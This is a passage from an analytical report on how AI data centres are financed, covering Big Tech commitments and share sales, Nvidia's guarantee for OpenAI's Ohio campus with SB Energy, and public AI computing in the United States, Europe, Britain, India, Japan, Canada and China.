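By the autumn the companies' future commitments of all kinds had passed $3 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, such as equipment and energy. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* attributes over $1 trillion of this to Alphabet, about eight times as much as a year earlier, and over $800 billion to Meta. The total includes items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices. Some payments are decades away, and many of the purchases will later be recorded as capital spending,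 so adding the $3 trillion to the yearly forecasts would count those purchases twice.

A tenant with a long lease bears the loss if its own customers leave. Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, most of them for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned investors that the length and prices of its leases may not match its contracts with customers. If OpenAI did not renew its contract, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings.

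### Share sales

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the buyers, who lose money if the investment fails. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. Alphabet increased the size of its share offerings to $84.75 billion in 2026, and in October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion. Meta has told investors it will need "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta plans $95bn stock offering to bankroll AI expansion* (2026).

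Meta's first $35 billion consists of $22.5 billion in common shares and about $12.5 billion in preferred stock that later converts into shares. Meta will not receive the money for the common shares immediately but intends to collect it by November 2027 under forward sale agreements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027* (2026). The other $60 billion is to come from gradual sales on the stock market, which will start only after Meta has introduced a class of non-voting shares. Buyers of these shares will help pay for the computing but have no vote on its use. CNA's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026) reports that the non-voting shares allow Meta to issue stock while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, keeps control.

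### Money from chip makers

Nvidia is buying $3 billion of Meta's shares, and AMD, a rival chip designer, is buying $1 billion. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier gives its customer money that the customer can spend on the supplier's products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) discusses the worry that these deals make chip sales look stronger than real demand would justify.

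Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy about $50 billion of products from Nvidia and $60 billion from AMD, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026), so Nvidia's investment in Meta would cover only 6% of its Nvidia order. The objection that chip makers are funding their own sales is stronger for AI developers, which have much less income of their own. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AMD said in July that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

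Nvidia has also promised to cover certain smaller cloud companies' obligations for land, power and buildings if they default, up to a total of $3.5 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). It has also announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, intended to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The agreements had not yet been finalized.

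Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and, since November 2026, its interim chief executive, says the company's investments carry limited risk. She expects AI laboratories to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. According to Fortune (2026), she argues that other customers could use the same hardware if a partner changed its plans. Shifting the hardware to other customers would work well if a single developer failed, but in a general slump Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as its shares in customers lost value and more of its guarantees came due.

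### How OpenAI and Anthropic pay their rent

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, such as advertising, to pay for their compute. They avoid most of the up-front cost by renting, but Anthropic's compute already costs nearly $10 billion a quarter, and OpenAI's agreement with Oracle alone is worth about $30 billion a year.

Both companies pay with money from model sales and from investors. As long as sales do not cover all their costs, they need new investors to pay part of the rent. If investors stopped funding a developer, its shareholders would lose money first, and then its landlords, who would have to find new tenants.

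Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that frontier developers have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit can support. A bank that lends to a data-center landlord for 20 years wants a tenant likely to be able to pay rent for that long. Chip makers with stronger finances have therefore backed developers' leases, as Nvidia has for OpenAI and Google has for Anthropic.

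### The southern Ohio campus

In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with about 8 gigawatts of IT power, nearly eight times the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest site in operation. The lease is for 20 years, and OpenAI pays only as each part is finished. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032. SB Energy, which is mostly owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the site. SB Energy (2026) gives the same terms in a joint release with Nvidia. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes a 10-year lease, which seems to be a mistake.

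SB Energy had about $439 billion of contracted future income, according to *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026). Spread over 20 years, that would average about $22 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025. The vast majority of SB Energy's contracted capacity is in Ohio.

This rent pays for land, power and buildings but not for chips. Nvidia, the only company allowed to supply them, expects to sell $150–200 billion of hardware for each generation of chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI is discussing separate financing for chip purchases that could reach $350 billion, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Lilly adds that this is the first campus OpenAI has leased directly. OpenAI would depend less on cloud companies there and more on SB Energy,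 Nvidia and whoever lends the money for the chips.

#### What Nvidia guarantees

Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus, and Nvidia can extend it to the remaining 3.75. The State of AI reports that Nvidia's filing with American securities regulators caps its total payments at $105 billion. Nvidia had earlier discussed a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole campus, and its shares fell 5% when the news came out.

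The guarantee takes effect only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same rent. If it cannot find one, it tries to sell the site, and if the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference. For example, if the minimum for one building were $10 billion and SB Energy could get only $7 billion for it, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. If the building had cost $12 billion, SB Energy's shareholders would bear the other $2 billion, or its lenders would if they had lent more than the guaranteed amount.

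The Next Web's headline goes slightly too far, because Nvidia says it also supports defined portions of the lease and power payments. The guarantee does not apply to unfinished buildings, so SB Energy and its lenders would have to absorb the loss if OpenAI failed during construction. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. OpenAI has also agreed to repay Nvidia for anything it pays out, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

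Nvidia could easily afford the maximum payment. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But such a payment would probably come due when its profits were much lower. The guarantee also gives Nvidia some control, because after a default it can choose among several remedies, including taking over the lease. Nvidia would then decide who used one of the largest AI sites in the world.

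Nvidia answers the charge of circular financing by saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease". This is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but the guarantee exists because lenders doubt that it can. The guarantee also makes SB Energy's loans cheaper, which lets SB Energy build more space for Nvidia's chips.

#### A developer with one main tenant

SB Energy had no data centre in operation when it filed to sell shares to the public in September 2026. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $138.7 million, mostly from renewable power, and lost $3.2 billion, largely because of warrants (rights to buy its shares on set terms) that it had given OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI* reports that the warrants' estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion in June. OpenAI has also invested $500 million in SB Energy,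 and SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI.

OpenAI has signed for 8 gigawatts, but much of the money to build them has not yet been raised. Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* (2026) reports that SB Energy calls itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI. When the companies announced the campus, they had not settled its financing. Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* cites people familiar with the plans, who expected a mix of shares, project loans and perhaps bonds. The share sale was to raise $5–7 billion, but SB Energy has since considered delaying it to December or to 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

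### Public money in private projects

The Ohio campus also depends on governments. Part of it stands on federal land where the United States once enriched uranium. The site's planned gas plants would have 9.2 gigawatts of capacity. SB Energy is to build them, the American government is to own them, and Japan is to finance them under a 2025 trade deal. If OpenAI pulled out, the two governments could be left with power plants that had lost their main customer, although other users on the grid could take some of the electricity.

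Tax breaks are a more common form of public support. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI sets this tax at zero in its model of what a typical one-gigawatt site costs. At a tax rate of 6%, an exemption on $10 billion of servers saves the buyer $600 million. The buyer saves again each time it replaces the servers, perhaps every five years or so.

Many local governments also grant property-tax abatements, which reduce or cancel the yearly tax on a site for an agreed period. Nobody has a reliable total for these, because many agreements are incomplete or hard to compare.

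OpenAI expects the Ohio project to generate "hundreds of millions of dollars" of state and local tax over its lifetime, which is surprisingly little. A 1% property tax on buildings worth $20 billion would raise $200 million a year, or $4 billion over 20 years, and the Ohio buildings will probably be worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a tax abatement, but its forecast makes sense only if the project gets a large one or much of the site is exempt as federal land.

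A tax break costs a state revenue only if the company would have come without it, in which case the state loses the full amount of the break. If the break attracts a data centre the state would otherwise have lost, the state gives up no revenue and gains some jobs and perhaps some property tax. Most states offer the sales-tax exemption, so it can hardly determine which of them a company chooses, and I expect much of it to go to projects that some state would have got anyway.

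### Can revenue justify the spending?

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that debt would pay for a growing part of the data-centre boom, and that the risks would grow if AI disappointed or needed less computing than expected. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, was less worried. He said that the largest companies had real earnings, unlike many firms in the dot-com bubble of the 1990s, and that they were largely funding the expansion from their own businesses. The Telegraph India's *Big tech’s artificial intelligence spending is accelerating (again)* reports both views. A year later the companies still have those earnings, but they fund a smaller share of the expansion from their own businesses.

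The companies defend their spending mainly by saying that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two Epoch AI analysts informally estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. If prices fell, however, revenue could grow more slowly than use.

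A rough calculation gives Amazon's defence some support. Epoch AI estimates that a data-centre owner needs to earn about 24% of the price of its servers and 13% of the price of its buildings each year to recover their cost with a normal return. Amazon planned to spend $125 billion in 2025. If two-thirds went on servers and a third on buildings, it needs to earn about $25 billion a year to do this. Its cloud sales are running $52 billion a year higher than twelve months ago. Some of that increase has to pay for electricity and staff, but it looks large enough. The $220 billion for 2026 requires another $45 billion a year on the same assumptions, so cloud sales have to keep growing at about their present pace.

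The yearly cost of a computing site depends heavily on how long its chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. An owner whose chips became obsolete early could lose money even if all of them were rented out.

Much of the future revenue also depends on a few customers. Cloud companies had over $2 trillion of orders waiting in August 2026, by Nvidia's count, but some of the largest are from AI developers that will need new investment to pay for them. In October 2025 Microsoft had about $400 billion of future sales under contract, plus a new $250 billion commitment from OpenAI that alone made up nearly 40% of the combined total. Microsoft and Oracle could lose a large part of their expected income if investors stopped funding OpenAI, even while the public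 used AI as much as before.

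## What governments own and what they could afford

A government does not need its computers to earn back their cost, and the larger states can raise far more money than any technology company. Yet the US government's three largest supercomputers together draw about 93 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. The biggest planned addition to the computing that US agencies use is a group of data centres that Amazon will own.

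### The Energy Department's supercomputers

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. Three of them house the country's fastest public supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. The department paid for these machines and owns them, and scientists use them for simulations as well as AI. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts, Frontier 24.6 and Aurora 38.7, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

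*About the Genesis Mission*, a set of Department of Energy slides from May 2026, puts the totals for the department's supercomputers much higher, at over 4 zettaflops of computing and about 230 megawatts. A zettaflop is 10^21 operations a second. The computing figure is for operations on heavily rounded numbers, which AI chips process fastest.

These totals almost certainly include machines that do not exist yet. Lux, the department's newest AI supercomputer, has a peak speed of 0.04 zettaflops, so it would take a hundred of them to reach 4 zettaflops. El Capitan has more chips, around 45,000, but they are older and slower and would add little to the total. Two machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Solstice and Equinox, would together provide 2.2 zettaflops, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. Argonne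 National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still lists both as "in the planning stages".

The slide's power figure, 230 megawatts, is harder to explain. Solstice and Equinox would have 110,000 Nvidia chips, which at 1,200 watts each would draw 132 megawatts. Adding the 93 megawatts of the three older machines gives 225, close to the slide's figure. But this leaves out the new machines' processors, network and cooling, and 3DTested's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers* gives 200 megawatts for Solstice alone. The department probably has around 100 megawatts of large supercomputers in operation, and the 230 is best read as a plan. Even 230 megawatts would be less than a quarter of New Carlisle's power.

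### Machines that the state shares with companies

The department now prefers to split the cost of AI computing with hardware makers. Lux, which opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, has over 4,000 AMD chips. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD, and the second, Discovery, should follow in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

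Oak Ridge operates Lux, while AMD supplies most of the components and some of the money (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). In return, AMD gets about half of the machine's time (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, 2026). The state therefore controls the hardware day to day but can use only about half of its time for public research.

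Argonne wants private investors to pay much more of the cost. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) called the 100,000-chip Solstice the department's largest AI supercomputer. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they would build, run and finance a national AI supercomputing centre on its land. It hopes to use little taxpayer money and estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026).

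*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre would also have about 100,000 chips, which Nvidia has agreed to supply. The centre may well be Solstice in a new form. The price is plausible. At the 1.7 kilowatts of IT power per chip used in the example of a 50,000-chip run, 100,000 chips need 170 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that building one gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, chips included, so 170 megawatts would cost about $7.5 billion.

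Investors who put in that much will want to own the machine or have priority access to much of its computing time. Argonne has asked for proposals on both ownership and access, including from organisations that might reserve capacity. Companies could therefore own most of the largest AI supercomputer on American government land, while the government provides the site and buys or negotiates for a share of the computing time.

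### The Genesis Mission's budget

Solstice, Equinox and Lux all serve the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years. The sums announced for it are large, but most are not for buying computers.

The sum in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers research awards, scientific data and the use of facilities at more than 15 federal agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) itemizes part of that sum. The National Science Foundation is putting over $400 million into test beds for experiments and $100 million into preparing data. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in 2027,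 but Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in November.

Companies and charities pledged more than $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026). FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* reports that eleven companies had promised $2.4 billion by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Much of this is credit for using the companies' own computers and models. The companies decide what a credit is worth, so a pledge of $1 billion may cost the donor much less. Scientists can use the hardware, but the state owns none of it, and the donors can stop giving.

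Congress has been less generous than the companies. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum that would set up several AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. If the department spent all of that on compute at Epoch AI's price, it would get 11 megawatts. Until Congress agrees on a budget, the laboratories are working with the previous year's funding under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

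The department has therefore funded the programme largely with money it already had. By the spring it had awarded $320 million for a shared computing and data platform and offered another $294 million to research teams. Most of this came from the department's regular budget, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. A 2025 budget law added $265 million for AI work at the department, including $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

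### Chips for the intelligence agencies and a cloud for the government

The White House has also approved a confidential request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report summarised in Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. These agencies use AI models on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet. The networks lack the newest chips, so the agencies cannot fully use or even test the latest models.

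At Epoch AI's price, $9 billion would buy about 200 megawatts, twice what the Energy Department's three largest machines draw. Amazon and other suppliers would have to build secure sites for the chips, with liquid cooling and enough power. The state would pay for the hardware, and perhaps own it, but a company would run the buildings. Building the sites would take a long time even if Congress approved the money at once. Congress had not approved it when Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* covered the plan, though the administration was diverting $800 million from elsewhere to get some computing sooner.

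Government agencies already run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud. Amazon has announced that it will spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of additional computing for American government customers, some of it for secret and top-secret work. Construction is due to start in 2026. Maruccia reports in *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud* that more than 11,000 agencies will be able to use the new capacity, with either Nvidia's chips or Amazon's own.

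In this arrangement the state only rents computing, and leaving would be expensive for both sides. Agencies avoid the up-front cost and pay for what they use, at a price that includes Amazon's profit. Amazon takes the risk that agencies will use less than it expects, and it cannot easily rent a top-secret data centre to anyone else.

| American project | Size | Who owns the hardware | State of progress |
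|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora | 93 MW | The state | Running |
| Lux | Over 4,000 chips | Joint investment by the state and AMD | Running |
| Solstice and Equinox | 110,000 chips | Not settled; the state wants mostly private money | Planned |
| Chips for intelligence agencies | $9 billion | Probably the state, in companies' data centres | Needs approval from Congress |
| Amazon's government cloud | Nearly 1,300 MW | Amazon, with the state as tenant | Building due to start in 2026 |

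The federal government can also be a landlord, as it is for part of OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. SB Energy will own the buildings there, so *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) overstates the government's role when it calls the data centre federally owned.

### Europe, Britain, India, Japan and Canada

The Center for a New American Security estimates that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media. Most of these projects are small, and in many the state subsidises computing that a company owns.

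The European Union's largest public supercomputer is JUPITER, in Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and draws 15.8 megawatts, and the EU and Germany paid for it. The EU also funds a network of smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and young companies access to computing. HPE has announced that it will build a €55 million supercomputer for one of them, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, with money from the EU, the German government and the state of Baden-Württemberg.

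The EU's plans for AI gigafactories are much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to support up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would be joint ventures in which companies put up much of the money, so the public would own only part of them at most. The companies' money would be needed because half a million chips, at 1.7 kilowatts each, would cost about $37 billion at Epoch AI's price, and the fund is worth roughly $23 billion. No gigafactory is running yet. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres, public and private, appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

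Britain owns a few research machines outright. The biggest for AI is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. That year the government promised up to £2 billion for public computing and said it would expand its AI research machines twentyfold by 2030.

India subsidizes the AI computing that its researchers and companies rent. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. Private providers buy and run the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. By early 2026, the providers had offered more than 38,000 chips through the scheme.

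Japan both owns AI computers and subsidises private ones. A national research institute owns ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer with about 6,100 Nvidia chips that opened in January 2025, and the economy ministry subsidises AI clouds owned by companies such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet. The government has promised over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for AI and semiconductors by 2030. Much of this is for chip factories, and some is loans and guarantees, so the total is not comparable with other countries' compute budgets.

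Canada set aside C$2 billion (about US$1.5 billion) in 2024. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, C$700 million for data centres built by companies and others, and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing. The large public machine in this plan had not yet been built in early 2026. One of the first big awards, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI developer Cohere to use a new data centre in Canada. CoreWeave, an American company, operates that data centre, so the award still left Canada dependent on a foreign owner.

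### What India's budget would buy

If a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, the $1.2 billion budget of India's programme would buy about 27 megawatts. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, this would provide some 33,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Less than half of the budget is for compute, and that part would buy 12 megawatts.

OpenAI's campus at Abilene in Texas had about 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, 30 times as much as the site India could buy with its whole budget. By the same estimate, the campus would cost $36 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) gives 1.2 gigawatts for the finished campus, which would be consistent with the 824 megawatts if that figure includes cooling. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene on more than 100,000 chips.

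The comparison is somewhat unfair to India, which has made more than 38,000 chips available to its researchers and companies by subsidising their rental. This is more than it could have bought, because the government pays only a fraction of the rental price, and only for the hours that approved users need. The scheme suits a country that wants many small users to have access, but the chips are spread over many providers, so they are of little use for a frontier training run.

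The White House requested the same amount, $1.2 billion, for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. That would also have paid for about 27 megawatts.

### What states could afford

The large states have money, even though they spend little on AI computing. The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 financial year and borrowed another $1.8 trillion. Nvidia, at the pace of its record quarter in autumn 2026, earns a profit of about $260 billion a year. American defence spending for 2027 will probably be close to $1 trillion, according to a senator quoted in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*, and the $9 billion for the intelligence agencies' chips would be less than 1% of that.

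The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon, show how much the United States was willing to spend when its leaders gave a technology priority. The table lists peak-year and total costs separately because writers often compare one with the other.

| Spending | Yearly, as a share of that year's US GDP | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4% at its peak | About $2 billion, or 0.9% of GDP in 1945 |
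| Apollo | About 0.4% at its peak | About $26 billion, or 3% of GDP in 1966 |
| Largest US technology companies | About 2% in 2026 | Still growing |

The 2% comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who put the companies' spending for 2026 at about $670 billion. The companies' own forecasts are somewhat higher. If those forecasts are right, spending in 2025 and 2026 together would exceed 3% of a year's GDP, about as much as Apollo cost in more than a decade. Some of the money goes to sites in other countries, and some goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but excluding both would not close the gap in yearly spending.

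If the United States again spent 0.4% of its GDP on one project, it would have about $130 billion a year, enough for 3 gigawatts of new computing at Epoch AI's estimated price. Each year's addition would be nearly three times the present size of New Carlisle. In the short run, though, the government would mostly outbid companies for chips that already had buyers, and prices would rise. It would also have to replace the chips every five years or so, while a dam or a motorway lasts for decades.

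Cost is a serious obstacle for states with smaller budgets. A one-gigawatt site would cost Canada about C$60 billion, an eighth of what its federal government collects in a year. India's central government spends around $600 billion a year, so the same site would take 7% of its budget, and India has much more urgent uses for the money. Either country could afford a 100-megawatt site, which would be useful for research but far too small to keep up with OpenAI or Google.

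The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, estimated that independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe almost $600 billion over ten years, GZERO Media reports. The EU could hardly find this money itself, as it is about 30% of the EU's own budget for the period. The member states have far larger budgets and could afford it if they agreed to pay together. The cost of $60 billion a year is roughly 0.3% of their combined economies, a little less than the share the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. President Macron has proposed something similar on a wider scale, with Europe, India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states pooling their computing and investment.

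### Why governments buy so little

The yearly budget process, which officials often blame, makes planning difficult, but it does not explain why both chambers of Congress considered the $1.2 billion request and turned it down. Congress votes on most American agencies' money one year at a time, and often late, so an agency cannot order a supercomputer for 2029 with money that expires next autumn. SB Energy and OpenAI, by contrast, can sign a lease for 20 years. But Apollo also depended on yearly votes, and Congress kept funding it.

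Slow procurement better explains what governments have failed to deliver. Equinox was due to start in the first half of 2026 and is still in planning. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. A public laboratory that rents nothing out would not lose that income, but it would open with chips a year further behind the newest ones. The state can be quicker. Lux had its first scientific users little more than a year after it was announced, though AMD's money and its own supply of chips probably helped. But slow procurement cannot explain why the White House asked for only $1.2 billion.

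Chips are scarce. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 edition of the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The list's organisers blame the AI boom, in which hyperscalers are buying up memory and other components, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Public laboratories place small orders, often late, which puts them at a disadvantage. But companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026, and the intelligence agencies' $9 billion is less than 1% of that. A government that ordered early and paid the market price could surely get that many chips.

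Staff may be harder to find. The Institute for Progress notes that private companies often have more talent, computing and money than federal research does. The national laboratories have run some of the world's largest computers for decades, so they could probably operate a large AI site. But they have much less experience training frontier models, and people with that experience earn far more at the companies than a laboratory could pay.

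A public supercomputer also brings in no revenue. Amazon can borrow for a data centre because tenants will pay for it, whereas a laboratory that gives its computing to scientists has to find the whole cost in its budget. Governments buy many things that earn nothing, including warships and telescopes, so the lack of revenue alone would not stop them from buying supercomputers. But it does explain why laboratories are now offering computing time to companies to make up for money that Congress has not provided. The Energy Department gave AMD half of Lux's time in exchange for investment, and Argonne is looking for customers to reserve part of its planned centre.

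AI computing also competes with other science programmes within the budget. The administration that requested $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation from $8.8 billion to $4 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). It also proposed a 13% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science (FedScoop, 2026, *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). The proposed cut to the foundation alone is four times the request for the new office. A growing deficit makes Congress wary of new programmes, but the administration itself did not make an exception for AI computing by giving up much else to fund it.

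For the United States, being able to rent probably matters more than any of this. American companies are already building the computing, are subject to American law, and compete for the government's business. An agency that rents from Amazon gets new chips without choosing a design years ahead, and if it needs less computing than it expected, Amazon is left with the idle hardware. The government could not have rented an atomic bomb programme in 1942 or a Moon programme in 1961, because no company was running one at its own expense.

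Renting computing power is less comfortable for Europe, India or Canada, because most of the companies that rent it out are American. That is why these governments talk about sovereign compute. They still own little of it, and the option of renting cannot fully explain why. The cost is also a greater burden for them, and a European government that built a large site alone would still have to buy its chips from American companies.

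None of these governments has committed to training its own frontier model, which is the main reason to own a gigawatt of computing in one place. The Genesis Mission began with 26 scientific and technical challenges, from fusion energy to nuclear waste, and now has 33. The executive order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but as the Institute for Progress points out, the Manhattan Project had one goal. The institute doubts that the Energy Department should try to match private spending on computing, and suggests that it might do better to coordinate others' work and reduce their risks. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April that the programme needed "a lot more" money than the White House had allocated, though he admitted that it had been difficult to work out exactly how much.

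## China and the Gulf, where the state directs or owns the investor

Roughly speaking, the state directs the investors in China and owns them in the Gulf. Alibaba is privately owned and listed on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges, but the Chinese government influences where it builds data centres and which chips it puts in them. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates controls G42, the country's leading AI company. Governments influence these investors' decisions, but the investors also compete for customers, and their aims sometimes differ from their governments'.

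### Who owns China's chips

Epoch AI's figure for China does not separate private owners from the state, but private internet platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably own the largest share. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, according to a copy of Epoch AI's site data published by Globaia. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia limited the H20 to about 15% of an H100's peak speed. By that measure the site is equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, but the H20 performs relatively better at inference because it has fast memory.

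Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and installs many of them in its own data centres. Its employees formally own the company. The state controls the three big telecom carriers, which all have sites at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, according to OKDIARIO's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots*. Two state banks also have complexes there, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). Local governments also own some computing centres, often through investment companies, after a rush to build them in 2023 and 2024. It is unclear how much they own in total.

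Private and state-owned companies often operate alongside each other. In Zhongwei, a city in the north-western region of Ningxia, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have data operations near a China Mobile data centre. A subsidiary of China Datang, a state-owned power company, runs the solar and wind farms meant to supply the cluster, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). A private company there may own its servers but depend on the state for its electricity and network.

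Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing in May 2026, about a seventh of China's total, according to official statistics reported in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. This implies a national total of roughly 2.1 million petaflops. That is equivalent to around 2 million H100s, since an H100 performs about one petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, at the precision usually used in Chinese statistics. The result fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimate that China has a tenth of the world's AI compute.

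### How Beijing steers investment

The state can enter a project as a shareholder, through a guidance fund. A central or local government starts the fund with public money, and state banks, state-owned companies and private investors add to it. The fund's managers buy shares in companies in industries the government wants to promote. The third phase of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2024. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, but adds that guidance funds complicate the comparison.

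The government also chooses where it wants data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, has eight national hubs. Eastern cities keep the work that needs an instant response, such as guiding driverless vehicles, while western regions take on data storage and model training. By the end of 2025 the hubs held over 80% of China's AI computing, according to the National Data Administration. This figure doesn't show how much computing has moved west, because the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong.

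Hub status gives a region priority access to digital infrastructure, but data centre operators there must keep hardware use at a set level and meet efficiency standards. New projects must also cover over 80% of their electricity use with renewable power or green certificates. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reports that large projects now need central government approval before construction starts, because Beijing wants to prevent speculative building. The central government can therefore stop a private data centre even if the company has the money and the local authorities want it.

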